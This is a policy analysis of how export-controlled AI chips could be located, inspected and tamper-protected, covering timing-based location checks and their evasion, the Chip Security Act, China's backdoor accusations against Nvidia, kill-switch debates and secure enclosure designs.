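An owner can easily delay a reply by holding it back or sending it along a longer route, which can mislead a system that uses several delays to pinpoint a computer. In experiments from 2010 that IAPS describes, such attacks moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74% chance of avoiding detection. A regulator can avoid this problem by setting a fixed time limit and treating any later reply as no proof of location, so that added delay can only make a chip look suspicious.

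An attacker cannot make the signal travel faster than light, but can remove the ordinary delays of the internet. This matters if the regulator bases its limits on typical traffic. Suppose that replies from 500 kilometres away usually take 10 milliseconds, so the regulator assumes that any reply this fast comes from within 500 kilometres. An owner with a direct private cable could send a reply that fast from almost 1,000 kilometres away.

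IAPS estimates that leasing such a cable between Kaliningrad and Gdansk would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month, which someone hiding thousands of GPUs could afford. The regulator could defeat this attack by using the physical limit instead of typical speeds, but many chips that are where their owners say they are would then reply too slowly. IAPS thinks more than half of the checks could fail under the strictest limit, based on some experiments with real landmarks.

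An attacker could also take over the landmarks and make them report false times. In one study, controlling a third of them was enough to move a computer's apparent position by about 700 kilometres. Landmarks close to a suspect data centre give the best measurements, but may also be the easiest for a hostile government to reach.

A later outline with the same title as the IAPS report, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, describes how the checks could work. Most GPUs cannot contact a landmark themselves, so the host processor would relay messages that the GPU had signed. The host should never have the GPU's key, or it could answer on the GPU's behalf. Each landmark would time about 20 replies and use the fastest, because congestion can only slow a reply.

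### When another machine has the key

A signed and correctly timed reply shows where the key is, but the chip may be elsewhere if someone has copied its key. Suppose an owner registers a GPU at a data centre in Malaysia and secretly moves it 2,500 kilometres away to China. If a computer in Malaysia forwards each challenge to the GPU and waits for the signature, the reply takes at least 25 milliseconds longer through fibre, which a strict time limit would catch. But if the owner copies the key before moving the GPU, the computer in Malaysia can sign the reply itself. The reply then arrives on time with a valid signature, so measuring the delay more precisely would not help.

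This can make the regulator's reasoning circular. The regulator trusts the GPU's attestation because the GPU is supposedly in an inspected building, where nobody could have opened it to copy the key. It believes the GPU is in that building because it received a signed, correctly timed reply. In the Malaysian example, both beliefs are false, yet each seems to confirm the other. The lists of approved machines that followed TEE.fail have the same problem if they rely only on signed location reports.

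Location checks signed by the GPU are still useful evidence, particularly against ordinary smugglers, because nobody has publicly copied the attestation key of a current data-centre GPU. Checks signed with the host's key would be much weaker evidence because of TEE.fail.

A site visit or a physical fingerprint can give the regulator evidence that doesn't depend on the key. Frequent checks might also help, because extracting a key in a laboratory would probably take the GPU offline for some time. After a long gap in replies, the regulator could send an inspector to test whether the original GPU had come back.

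Quantum physics may eventually offer another way to verify a chip's location. In an experiment at NIST, physicists checked a device's location by sending it one of a pair of entangled photons, particles of light with linked properties. Nobody can copy the quantum information in such a photon without disturbing it. The two landmarks were 195 metres apart, and one of the physicists expects practical use to be more than a decade away, according to Help Net Security's *Quantum position verification could lock remote hackers out, NIST shows* (2026). The method would locate only the device that measures the photon, so a regulator would still have to establish that the GPU was beside it.

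### Chips that don't answer

Location checks need a working chip with a network connection. Avellar (2026) points out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that these checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. This was the weakness in the Supermicro case, because Company-1 could claim its servers were in storage. A system that only waited for chips to report would have received nothing, whether the servers were still in their boxes or already running in China.

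A deadline would make this excuse harder to use. For example, regulators could require buyers to connect each GPU within 60 days of delivery, or accept an inspection if they needed longer. Buyers would also have to report when they resold, repaired or scrapped a chip. The regulator would then know which GPU to ask about, though not where a missing one was.

Some data centres deliberately have no connection to the internet, often for security. A regulator could let the owner run a landmark inside the building, but would then have to trust the owner not to alter it. An inspector could bring a trusted device instead. The device would confirm the GPUs' location only during the visit unless the inspector left it in a sealed enclosure.

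Slow networks can also cause honest chips to fail a location check. A message from Moscow to New York may go back and forth across Europe and travel about 11,050 kilometres, although the direct distance is around 7,500. Congestion adds further delay. If 1% of 100,000 honest GPUs failed a check on a given day, the regulator would have 1,000 cases to investigate.

Repeating the check reduces these false alarms. If each day's failures were independent, only about one honest GPU every ten days would fail three days in a row. But all the GPUs in a data centre with a poor connection may fail every day. Its owner could ask the regulator to put a landmark nearby or send an inspector. A slow reply should start an investigation but not count as evidence of smuggling.

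The landmarks themselves would be fairly cheap. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports an IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each a year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in all. IAPS's 2024 report estimated that a software-based system would cost less than $1 million over several years. The highest of these figures is about the price of 23 servers with eight B300s each. Renting cloud servers as landmarks, as a demonstration on H100s did, could save money.

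### What should an inspector check?

An inspector can find a warehouse of replicas that no network check would reveal, but reading labels is not enough. The inspector should choose the servers, switch them on, disconnect them from outside networks and send the GPUs fresh challenges from a trusted computer. The inspector should also fingerprint the GPUs where possible.

A random sample may be enough to detect large-scale smuggling. If a tenth of a customer's GPUs were missing, checking 29 positions at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing GPU. If half were missing, checking ten would give a 99.9% chance. These checks don't damage the chips, unlike the imaging that inspectors need to find hardware trojans.

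The visits must also be hard to predict. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that people who know when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment first. An owner with several data centres could also move the same real GPUs from one to another before each visit. Checking all the sites on the same day, or matching each GPU's identity against earlier visits, would make this much harder.

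Avellar considers on-site inspections effective but labour-intensive, and best suited to high-risk exports. Video tours are cheaper, but an owner could stage them or fake the footage with AI. Avellar suggests using network checks first and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. Private auditors could add capacity, but the US government has no system for approving them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency responsible for export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology.

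This combination would work well against ordinary smugglers. A government that controls the data centre is harder to deal with, because it could refuse access or delay the inspector at the gate. The regulator would then have to treat the refusal itself as a violation.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor GPUs across several data centres. According to the Argentine news site Infobae, Nvidia confirmed at the time that the tool could identify which country a GPU was in, but did not say whether this would help against smuggling.

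On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas AI cloud companies to use the tool. It will verify which GPUs they have and where, so that the Commerce Department can audit them. Nvidia also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs.

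This useful step answers the objection that nobody can track chips across a large number of data centres. Its value against a dishonest customer depends on how the tool works. A location supplied by the customer's own software would be weak evidence, because the customer could alter that software. A timed reply with a fresh signature from each GPU would be much stronger. The requirement also covers only some cloud companies, so a reseller posing as another kind of business might avoid it.

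### The industry's objections

In July 2025, trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association called for a technical review of location checks before Congress passed any law on them, and warned that the costs could be too high for a measure that might not work. In March 2026, the association called the proposed requirements new, untested and potentially unworkable, according to Infobae.

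Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports tracking chips, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do it. He says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, quotes Nvidia as saying publicly that tracking software is "technically feasible to develop".

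The associations had a fair point about scale, because a demonstration on a few H100s does not show how many false alarms a worldwide system would produce. But a system could start with high-risk exports, with no automatic penalties while the regulator measured its error rate. Nvidia's November announcement makes it harder to argue that such a trial would be impractical.

In September 2026, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a study of location verification for export enforcement. According to Infobae, they concluded that timing replies was cheaper than the other available methods, site inspections and sworn statements from companies. A sworn statement could support a later prosecution, but it would not have stopped someone willing to forge a lease.

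Critics also worry that tracking functions could give hackers a new way to break into chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* warns that the government might later demand kill switches, which could disable chips remotely. China has also objected to tracking.

### What would the Chip Security Act require?

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a matching bill in the House six days later, according to AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The Act originally required export-controlled chips to have a way of verifying their location, with a deadline of 180 days after it became law. An August 2025 amendment, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), extended the deadline to a year.

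The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a broader version in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require mechanisms that allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted". Rehman explains that the mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and that periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site would be enough. The department would choose which methods to require.

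This flexibility helps owners of disconnected data centres, but it allows the kind of inspection that allegedly failed at Company-1. An inventory based on serial-number stickers might satisfy the Act without showing that the GPUs were there. The Commerce Department should therefore require inspectors to test the chips.

The Standard reports that chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected their products had reached prohibited users. But the bill would not require a kill switch or any mechanism that stops a chip from working outside an approved area. A smuggled GPU could therefore keep running after the regulator discovered it was missing. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027, under which advanced chips would need a licence to operate.

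By November 2026, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December the last senator whose approval the Act needed agreed to include it in the final bill. Eastland describes the requirement as either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill by 4 December, but it has passed one every year for half a century, so the Act was likely to become law.

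## Why do chip buyers fear the controls themselves?

A control that a chip's owner could switch off would be useless to a regulator who distrusts that owner. The owner therefore has to run code that it cannot remove or fully inspect, signed by an American company that must obey the US government. If Nvidia keeps the control's code secret, smugglers may take longer to find a flaw in it, but honest buyers cannot check what else the code does.

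This problem became a public dispute in July 2025, before any law required such a control.

### China's accusation against the H20

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker GPU, to sell in China under US export rules. The Trump administration blocked those sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in mid-July. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the risk of backdoors, which are hidden ways to enter or control a device.

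Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the notice. Citing unnamed American AI experts, the CAC said that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It also noted that US lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions. Ten days earlier, China's Ministry of State Security had warned that foreign manufacturers might control devices through hidden signals.

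The CAC published no code, recorded network traffic or test results. Heise's *"Sophisticated" backdoors* (2025) reported that there was no known confirmation that the technology existed and that it was unclear which experts the CAC meant. The claim about tracking may have come from comments in May by Bill Foster, the congressman who supports tracking chips. He told Reuters that Nvidia's chips already contained much of the technology needed to track them, and independent experts agreed. This meant that someone could build a location check from existing features, but it was not evidence that Nvidia was already tracking anyone or that the chips had a remote shutdown function.

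Nvidia denied the accusation, saying its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*).

Nvidia's denial is difficult to prove. Chinese engineers could run H20s on an isolated network and record every message the machines tried to send. This would probably reveal regular reports to an outside server, but it could easily miss a function that waits for a rare trigger. The public evidence doesn't support China's accusation, but buyers who can't inspect the firmware or the circuits have only Nvidia's word that the accusation is false.

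### Did buyers leave?

The summons was not a penalty, but according to Geopolitechs, it worried Nvidia because of what had happened to Micron. The American memory maker failed a CAC security review in 2023. Some operators of critical infrastructure had to stop using its products, and other Chinese companies became cautious about buying them.

In August 2025, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV called Nvidia's H20 chip unsafe, outdated and bad for the environment, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors* describes a security review of Nvidia's chips, during which the authorities urged companies to buy Chinese GPUs.

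In January 2026, China also restricted imports of the more powerful H200, which the United States had just agreed to let Nvidia sell there. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* (2026) reports that officials allowed purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research. Chinese companies had ordered about 2 million H200s for 2026, worth more than $54 billion. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent later received approval to buy over 400,000, according to Cybernews' *An empty building in China just got approved to buy Nvidia chips*. But in an August filing, Nvidia said the Chinese government's restrictions had limited its sales to a small quantity, according to Gândul's *Cea mai valoroasă companie de cipuri din lume, Nvidia*. By late November, Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China.

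It is hard to know how much of this was about backdoors. Antena 3's *Peste un milion de comenzi în aer* reports that officials gave companies no explanation for the H200 restrictions. China also wants to support its own chipmakers and may have been using the imports as a bargaining tool.

Many Chinese buyers still want the chips. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia's China Problem Deepens as Blacklisted, PLA-Linked University Acquires H200 Chips* describes procurement records from 2026 that show several universities buying restricted Nvidia GPUs. One with military links paid about $123,000 for two H200s in October. Even the Ministry of State Security, which had warned about foreign backdoors, has spent at least two years helping Chinese companies acquire and smuggle advanced chips, according to foreign officials cited in Buckley and Barnes's *China's spies set sights on AI semiconductors years before Nvidia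 scandal*.

So the fear of backdoors probably gave Beijing one more reason to restrict Nvidia, but it did not end demand.

### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* sets out the company's objection to controls that could disable a GPU remotely. Its argument has three main premises:

1. A built-in remote control is a single point of failure.
2. Hackers and hostile governments will find a way to use it.
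3. Customers will lose trust in American technology and buy something else.

The first premise holds for a switch that works on every chip and is controlled by a single key. Nvidia contrasts such a switch with defence in depth, in which an attacker has to defeat several layers of protection. But designers can add layers to a control too, for example by requiring several signatures or giving each data centre its own key.

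The second premise is plausible, but if the chip accepts only signed commands, an attacker who finds a kill switch also needs the private key or a flaw in the signature check to use it. Console hackers found such flaws, but they usually had physical access to the console. Someone who wants to disable other people's GPUs has to do it over a network. Key theft is a more realistic danger, because many signing keys have leaked from hardware companies.

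China's reaction gives the third premise some support, since a tracking law caused trouble for Nvidia when it was only a proposal. But the Chinese government imposed the restrictions, often against the wishes of companies that wanted to buy. A better test will be whether customers in other countries leave once tracking becomes compulsory.

### The Clipper chip

Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper chip, which the US government introduced in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls. The National Security Agency designed the chip's encryption so that the police could still listen with legal authorisation.

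Matt Blaze's *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* explains the system. Each call was encrypted with its own session key. Before two chips could communicate, they had to exchange a Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), which contained a copy of the session key encrypted with the sending chip's permanent key. The government kept a copy of every chip's permanent key, so the police could recover the session key from the LEAF and decrypt the call.

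The receiving chip was supposed to reject a call without a valid LEAF. But it did not have the sender's permanent key, so it could not check that the LEAF contained the right session key. Instead it relied on a 16-bit checksum, a short number that should match the rest of the message.

A 16-bit checksum has 2<sup>16</sup> = 65,536 possible values, so a random string has a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could test random strings until one passed, which would take 65,536 attempts on average, or about 22 minutes assuming 50 attempts a second. The user could then make a strongly encrypted call with a fake LEAF that was useless to the police.

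*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) made this flaw public. Blaze had worked with a prototype of a related device, the Tessera card, according to *Matt Blaze's Clipper attack* (smb, 1994), a summary by an AT&T colleague. An AT&T spokesman argued that Clipper telephones were different because their users could not access the LEAF. NIST (1994) replied that the technology still met its basic objective of secure communications that the police could lawfully tap, and noted that its use was voluntary.

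The flaw that Blaze exploited let users escape the government's control, but it did not let hackers listen to other people's calls or steal the government's store of keys, which was a tempting target. The flaw is therefore better evidence for a regulator's worry that owners will defeat the control than for Nvidia's claim that a backdoor would be a gift to hackers.

Clipper's commercial failure fits Nvidia's third premise better. The chip was defunct by 1996. But its potential customers could choose other encryption that the government had no key to, whereas a company training a large AI model has few good alternatives to Nvidia. Clipper's encryption method was also classified, so outsiders couldn't examine it properly, a mistake that supporters of AI chip controls could avoid.

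### Location reports are not kill switches

Location checks give the regulator no way to stop a GPU. An attacker who took over the regulator's servers could make honest customers look like smugglers, but their chips would keep working.

Some buyers would still object because a foreign government could learn from location reports how many GPUs a military laboratory has and where they are. Buyers may also expect location tracking to lead to a kill switch. In May 2025, Foster told Reuters he was planning a bill that would both track chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting. The Chip Security Act does not include the startup block, but Foster still wants it.

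Nvidia's position on tracking has changed. *No Backdoors* accepts software tools that customers choose to use but rejects hardware controls they can't refuse. Nvidia's monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, was at first acceptable by that standard, because customers could choose whether to install it and the software could read information from a GPU but not change its settings. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tool estimates a GPU's location from message delays and other measurements. Nvidia now requires emerging overseas cloud companies to use it, so they know about the tracking but can no longer refuse it.

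The program customers install is open source, so they can see what it collects. But Nvidia says the GPU's signed measurements go to its own verification service, which reports only whether the GPU passed. Customers still have to trust that service and the closed firmware that produced the measurements. For a regulator, the problem is that the tool supports attestation only on Blackwell and Rubin, not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

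### The power Nvidia already has

Secure boot already gives Nvidia considerable power over its customers' chips, because the chips run only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Petrie and Aarne think Nvidia could probably write firmware for existing accelerators that stops working without regular authorisation. So even if Nvidia is right that its GPUs have no kill switch, it could probably add one with an update.

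This weakens the argument that a control would expose buyers to an entirely new danger, because Nvidia could already carry out a secret order from Washington through an update.

Unlike a remote kill command, an update needs the owner's cooperation. The owner can try it on ten GPUs before installing it on 10,000, or refuse it altogether. Compulsory updates would remove much of this protection, so a regulator who demands them should give customers time to test each one and let them read the source code.

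### Requiring several signatures

*Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a design meant to reassure both sides. A separate security processor would sit between each accelerator and the outside world and enforce the agreed rules. Its design and firmware would be public. It would accept new rules only if *k* of *n* authorised parties had signed them, and it would never send out information without the owner's knowledge. Owners could use the chips in a data centre with no internet connection and bring in updates by hand.

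As with split key custody, no government could impose a change alone, but if an update needs signatures from *k* of *n* governments, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them could block it. If five governments held keys and an update needed four signatures, any two could block it. Blocking matters more here because the processor might stop the chip unless it receives an update every three months or so, in which case two governments could shut down every chip by not signing.

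Petrie and colleagues suggest letting every chip return to a permanently approved set of basic rules. These might limit only how many chips can work together at full speed. A deadlock would then no longer stop the chips completely, though it could still end a training run that needed 10,000 of them.

The escape route creates a security problem because rollback protection could never block the permanently approved version. If that version had a flaw, owners could return to it and exploit the flaw for as long as the chips lasted. Its code should therefore be very short, and independent teams should examine it before anyone promises to approve it permanently.

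Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that adding a processor with so much access to the accelerator also gives hackers something new to attack. In response to the fear of surveillance, they point out that governments already have cruder options, such as allowing only licensed cloud companies to buy powerful chips and then ordering those companies to watch their customers. This comparison is fair for a company's own government, but a foreign government would find it harder to give such orders.

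### Open designs

Buyers could rely less on promises if they could inspect the design. OpenTitan, a project that Google and several partners launched in 2019, publishes the circuits and firmware of a root of trust. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed, is an open root of trust that chip designers can build into a larger processor. Chinese engineers could read either design without Nvidia's permission.

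Publishing the design also helps attackers look for flaws, but the risk is reasonable because AI tools are making secret code easier to analyse anyway. The circuits can be public as long as the keys they use stay secret.

Reproducible firmware would let buyers check the code that a chip actually uses. Normally, two people who compile the same source code may get slightly different files, because the result can include details such as the date. With a reproducible build, everyone gets exactly the same file. A buyer could then:

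- read the source code and compile it;
- calculate the hash of the resulting file;
- compare it with the hash of the firmware that the maker signed;
- ask the chip for an attestation and look for the same hash.

If someone added a shutdown command to the signed file but not to the published source, the hashes would differ. The check works only if the buyer can read all the code, and it could still miss a backdoor that looks like an ordinary programming mistake.

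An open root of trust would cover only a small part of an AI accelerator. The accelerator's other control processors and their firmware could remain secret, and any of them might contain a way to stop the chip. Petrie and Aarne warn that spreading governance functions throughout an accelerator would make them harder to audit. They suggest putting the functions in separate blocks whose designs the maker could publish.

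Building in new circuits would also take time. Petrie and Aarne estimate that once a manufacturer begins serious work on chips with built-in governance hardware, they would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older chips in frontier AI development. Publishing firmware for existing chips would be much quicker, though Nvidia would have to give up some of its trade secrets.

### Does the delivered chip match the design?

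A factory could make a chip that differs from the published design, even if a buyer has read every line of that design and found nothing wrong. Comparing hashes would not reveal the change, because an altered chip could return the expected hash while running something else. Even firmware that works as described can't prevent a hidden circuit from switching the chip off.

Inspectors have to examine the silicon itself, which is slow and unreliable even with the design files because imaging destroys the chip and becomes harder as circuits shrink. An open security block would at least give them a small area to compare with a public layout. But most foundries will not let a chip company publish the exact shapes of their standard cells, so inspectors might still have to sign confidentiality agreements.

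Nvidia and the buyer should select the chips for inspection together, by drawing serial numbers at random from chips already delivered. If Nvidia chose alone, it could supply clean chips for inspection and altered ones for use. A buyer choosing alone could tamper with a chip and blame Nvidia. The two should jointly seal the selected chips and divide them between two laboratories. The samples should come from each customer's own deliveries, because a government that wanted a backdoor in Chinese data centres would not need to alter anyone else's chips.

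If inspectors found no backdoor in a sample of chips, it would be much less likely that every chip has one. But a few selected chips could still have been altered, which might be enough for spying.

### If someone misuses the control key

The most dangerous kind of control would be a command that permanently disables any chip, signed with a single key and sent over the internet. Destroying 100,000 B300 GPUs would cause about $6.9 billion of damage at the American price, not counting lost work. Nvidia notes that hospitals and air-traffic systems use its GPUs, so a command that reached those machines could endanger lives.

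Export rules don't need a control this destructive. A chip could pause instead of breaking, and it could wait two weeks before carrying out an order so that its owner has time to challenge a false one. The delay would give a smuggler two more weeks of computing, a small loss for the regulator because chips can run for years. Using separate keys for different regions would also limit the damage from a stolen key.

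Licences that need renewing are safer if the licence key is stolen, because a thief can use it only to keep chips running, not to shut them down. But if the regulator's servers fail, chips can't renew their licences and will stop when those expire. Petrie's example licence lasts just under six days of continuous use, so a one-week outage would stop every chip in constant use. If licences lasted a year and expired evenly over that time, the same outage would stop only about 2% of chips. The regulator has to weigh the security benefit of short licences against the risk of a worldwide shutdown. An independent body could hold emergency licences to cover an outage.

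Foreign buyers probably worry more about deliberate misuse of the controls than about theft. The US government banned sales of the H20 and allowed them again within about three months. An ordinary export ban stops only new deliveries, but a government that controls licences could also shut down chips that a customer had already paid for, perhaps to gain an advantage in a trade dispute.

Requiring the buyer's own government to approve any shutdown would prevent this, but it would also let that government protect smugglers, as China's might. Shared control therefore suits a treaty in which each side accepts limits on its own chips. A licence lock that needed China's approval to shut chips down would be nearly useless for enforcing American export controls against China.

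## How much tamper protection is possible, and how much is needed?

Even if governments agree on who may change a chip's rules, they still have to stop the chip's owner from opening the server and bypassing those rules. Tamper-evident devices keep traces of interference for an inspector to find, while tamper-responsive devices detect interference and then erase their secrets or disable the chip.

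Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though the cost per device is hard to estimate. A regulator therefore has to decide how much protection is enough for each job.

### Detecting a break-in

The simplest protection is a seal across a lid or door. Inspectors who monitor nuclear materials combine seals with cameras that run continuously, and data centres usually have such cameras already. A seal needs no power, but it reveals tampering only when somebody inspects it. A skilled attacker may also be able to open and close it without leaving a trace, as is apparently possible with some Cold War designs.

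A conductive mesh is a long metal track that winds back and forth through the walls of an enclosure. A circuit inside keeps measuring the track's resistance or capacitance (its ability to hold charge). If a drill damages the track, the reading changes and the circuit can respond within milliseconds. An attacker might still get through by drilling a hole narrower than the gaps in the mesh, or by wiring a bypass around the part they want to cut. The circuit needs constant power, so the enclosure needs a battery for shipping and outages.

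An enclosure PUF does not need the battery. It relies on small manufacturing differences between meshes, much like the GPU fingerprints that Tee and Happel measured. At start-up, a circuit measures the mesh and derives a secret key from the result, which decrypts data the chip needs. If someone has drilled through the mesh while the power was off, the key will be wrong and the data will stay encrypted. Calculating the key may take seconds, which is too slow to stop an attack on a running chip, so O'Gara and colleagues suggest that the circuit switch to continuous monitoring after start-up.

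This works well for an attestation key, because each chip has a different one, but less well for a licence lock that depends on encrypted firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that a rogue employee at the chip maker could leak one readable copy of the firmware, which might then unlock every chip.

Another method sends radio waves through the enclosure and measures how they reflect. It could help protect openings such as air vents, where a continuous mesh would block airflow. But tests of the prototype that Petrie and Aarne cite used only metal probes.

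An owner can also attack without breaking into the enclosure, for example by glitching the voltage through the power cable. Designers can add sensors for voltage, temperature, laser light and radiation. None of these would detect someone outside the box recording its electromagnetic emissions, as Horvath and colleagues did with a gaming card from a metre away. Preventing that requires shielding, or security circuits that leak very little.

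### Erasing a key or destroying a chip

If the regulator only wants to protect a secret, the enclosure can erase it if it detects tampering. A GPU without its attestation key cannot sign reports, true or false, and the regulator would notice that the reports had stopped. But the GPU's arithmetic units would still work, so erasing the key would not enforce a licence.

To enforce a licence, the tamper response has to disable the chip before the attacker can interrupt it. Petrie and Aarne describe three ways to do this. A charged capacitor could send a destructive voltage through the chip, which would require no change to the main die. Designers could instead scatter thousands of antifuses across the die, which are tiny links that stay open until a high voltage permanently closes them. The chip would work only while the antifuses had the right pattern of open and closed links. A more experimental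 option is nanothermite, a reactive coating that burns hot enough to destroy the circuits beneath it. All three need energy stored inside the enclosure, since an attacker would begin by cutting the power.

False alarms are expensive if the response to tampering is to destroy the chip. If a data centre has 10,000 GPUs in separate enclosures, and each enclosure has one false alarm every 100 years on average, there would be 100 false alarms a year. If each destroyed a $69,000 GPU, the owner would lose $6.9 million of hardware a year, and some of the failures would interrupt training runs. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would lose one about every nine hours.

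The enclosure could instead pause the chip and wait for an inspector. False alarms would then do much less damage, but a real attacker would have time to disarm the destructive response.

### What the best certified devices can do

Banks and governments already use tamper-responsive devices to store cryptographic keys. The US standard for them, FIPS 140, has four security levels. Level 2 requires visible evidence of tampering, and level 3 also requires the device to erase its secrets if someone opens a cover. At level 4, the device must detect penetration from any direction and protect itself against abnormal voltages and temperatures.

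In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices certified to level 4, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of them. But their makers publish little about the defences, so it is unclear how well the devices would resist an attack by a state.

An older IBM coprocessor, the 4758, was also certified to level 4. In 2001, Mike Bond and Richard Clayton at the University of Cambridge extracted its keys without opening it. They used a flaw in its banking software to make it export keys in a form they could crack. They needed about 20 minutes of access and a circuit board that cost less than $1,000. The enclosure worked as designed, so even a perfect enclosure might not protect an AI chip whose firmware had a similar flaw.

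These devices are also much easier to enclose than an AI accelerator, because they give off little heat. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. An extra layer between a chip and its cooler raises the chip's temperature by

temperature rise = power × thermal resistance

A layer with a thermal resistance of 0.01°C per watt, an illustrative figure, would make a 25-watt card 0.25°C hotter and a B200 12°C hotter.

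The enclosure can instead surround both the chip and its cooler, but the heat still has to pass through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest letting air in through metal foam that leaves no straight path for a probe. With liquid cooling, the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and pass its heat to a second loop outside.

AI hardware also needs frequent repairs. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's Llama 3 training run, which used about 16,000 H100s and was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions. A technician who opens an enclosure to replace a part has the same access as an attacker.

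Fast links are the third difficulty. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with other GPUs over NVLink, Nvidia's connection between GPUs. If this traffic leaves the enclosure, it needs encryption to prevent the owner from reading or altering it. At roughly 75 operations per byte, the share of the H100's low-precision computing capacity needed for this is

(900 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 75) / (1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 3.4%

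The slower connection to the host would need only about 0.5%. Dedicated circuits could do the work more efficiently, and Blackwell already encrypts links between GPUs. This problem therefore looks easier to solve than cooling or repair.

### Chip, tray, rack or building?

Designers could put the protected boundary around anything from a single chip to a whole data centre. In Nvidia's NVL72, a tray holds four Blackwell GPUs and the complete system holds 72.

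| Boundary | Main advantages | Main problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip | Protection can start early in the supply chain; attackers need very precise tools | Little room for cooling; most traffic crosses the boundary; needs the chip maker's help |
| Tray | Can also protect the host processor and its memory | Must fit each tray design; power, coolant and data all pass through the walls |
| Rack | Uses standard dimensions; traffic between its GPUs stays inside | Frequent repairs; one successful break-in exposes 72 GPUs |
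| Data centre | Can use existing walls, locks and cameras | Many people and parts go in and out; the operator usually employs the guards |

A tray or rack enclosure could also keep an interposer away from the host's memory slots, and so block the attack that TEE.fail used to steal Intel's key. An enclosure around the GPU alone would leave those slots exposed.

Larger enclosures are quicker to design because they need less adaptation to each chip, but they contain more parts that can fail. If 5% of GPUs failed each year, an enclosure with *m* GPUs would have a 1 − 0.95<sup>*m*</sup> chance of at least one failure in a year. That is 5% for one GPU, 19% for a tray of four and 98% for a rack of 72.

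The owner could include spare GPUs and leave the rack sealed instead of opening it to replace failed ones. At the same failure rate, about ten of the 72 GPUs would fail over three years. Spares suit the NVL72 because its GPUs connect through central switches, but Google arranges its TPUs in a grid, where a failed chip can interrupt the routes between its neighbours.

To protect a whole building, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for construction that meets US government rules for secure facilities, entrances that stop one person from slipping in behind another, and shielded racks for the systems that handle the most sensitive models. These measures would help an AI company keep spies out. A regulator that suspects the company itself would also need its own cameras and seals, and control over who may open the racks.

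For the next few years, sealed racks with cameras and regular inspections look like the most practical choice. Protection inside the chip would be stronger, but it will take longer to arrive.

### A separate processor in a secure enclosure

A secure enclosure protects its contents, but something still has to check how the owner uses the chip. Petrie and Aarne would put the jointly controlled security processor from the *Interim Report* inside the enclosure. They call it a "guarantee processor" and the whole design "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (flexHEG). An earlier outline, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), included an option to route instructions through this processor before the accelerator could load them. The memo also called for a tamper-resistant clock.

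In the strongest version, the guarantee processor controls an "interlock", a component that all data entering or leaving the enclosure must pass through. The interlock encrypts outgoing data so that only approved accelerators can read it. The guarantee processor can therefore identify which chips are working together, even if it has little information about how each chip works inside.

This makes it possible to count the operations behind a model trained on thousands of chips. A single running total would count some work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. B's total of 3,000 includes A's 2,000, so if A added it to its own total, it would get 5,000, although the chips did only 3,000 operations.

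FlexHEG avoids this by sending a log with the data. A's log reads "A: 2,000", and B returns "A: 2,000; B: 1,000". A's interlock keeps the highest figure logged for each chip and adds those figures to get 3,000. For a million chips, the log would take about 30 megabytes.

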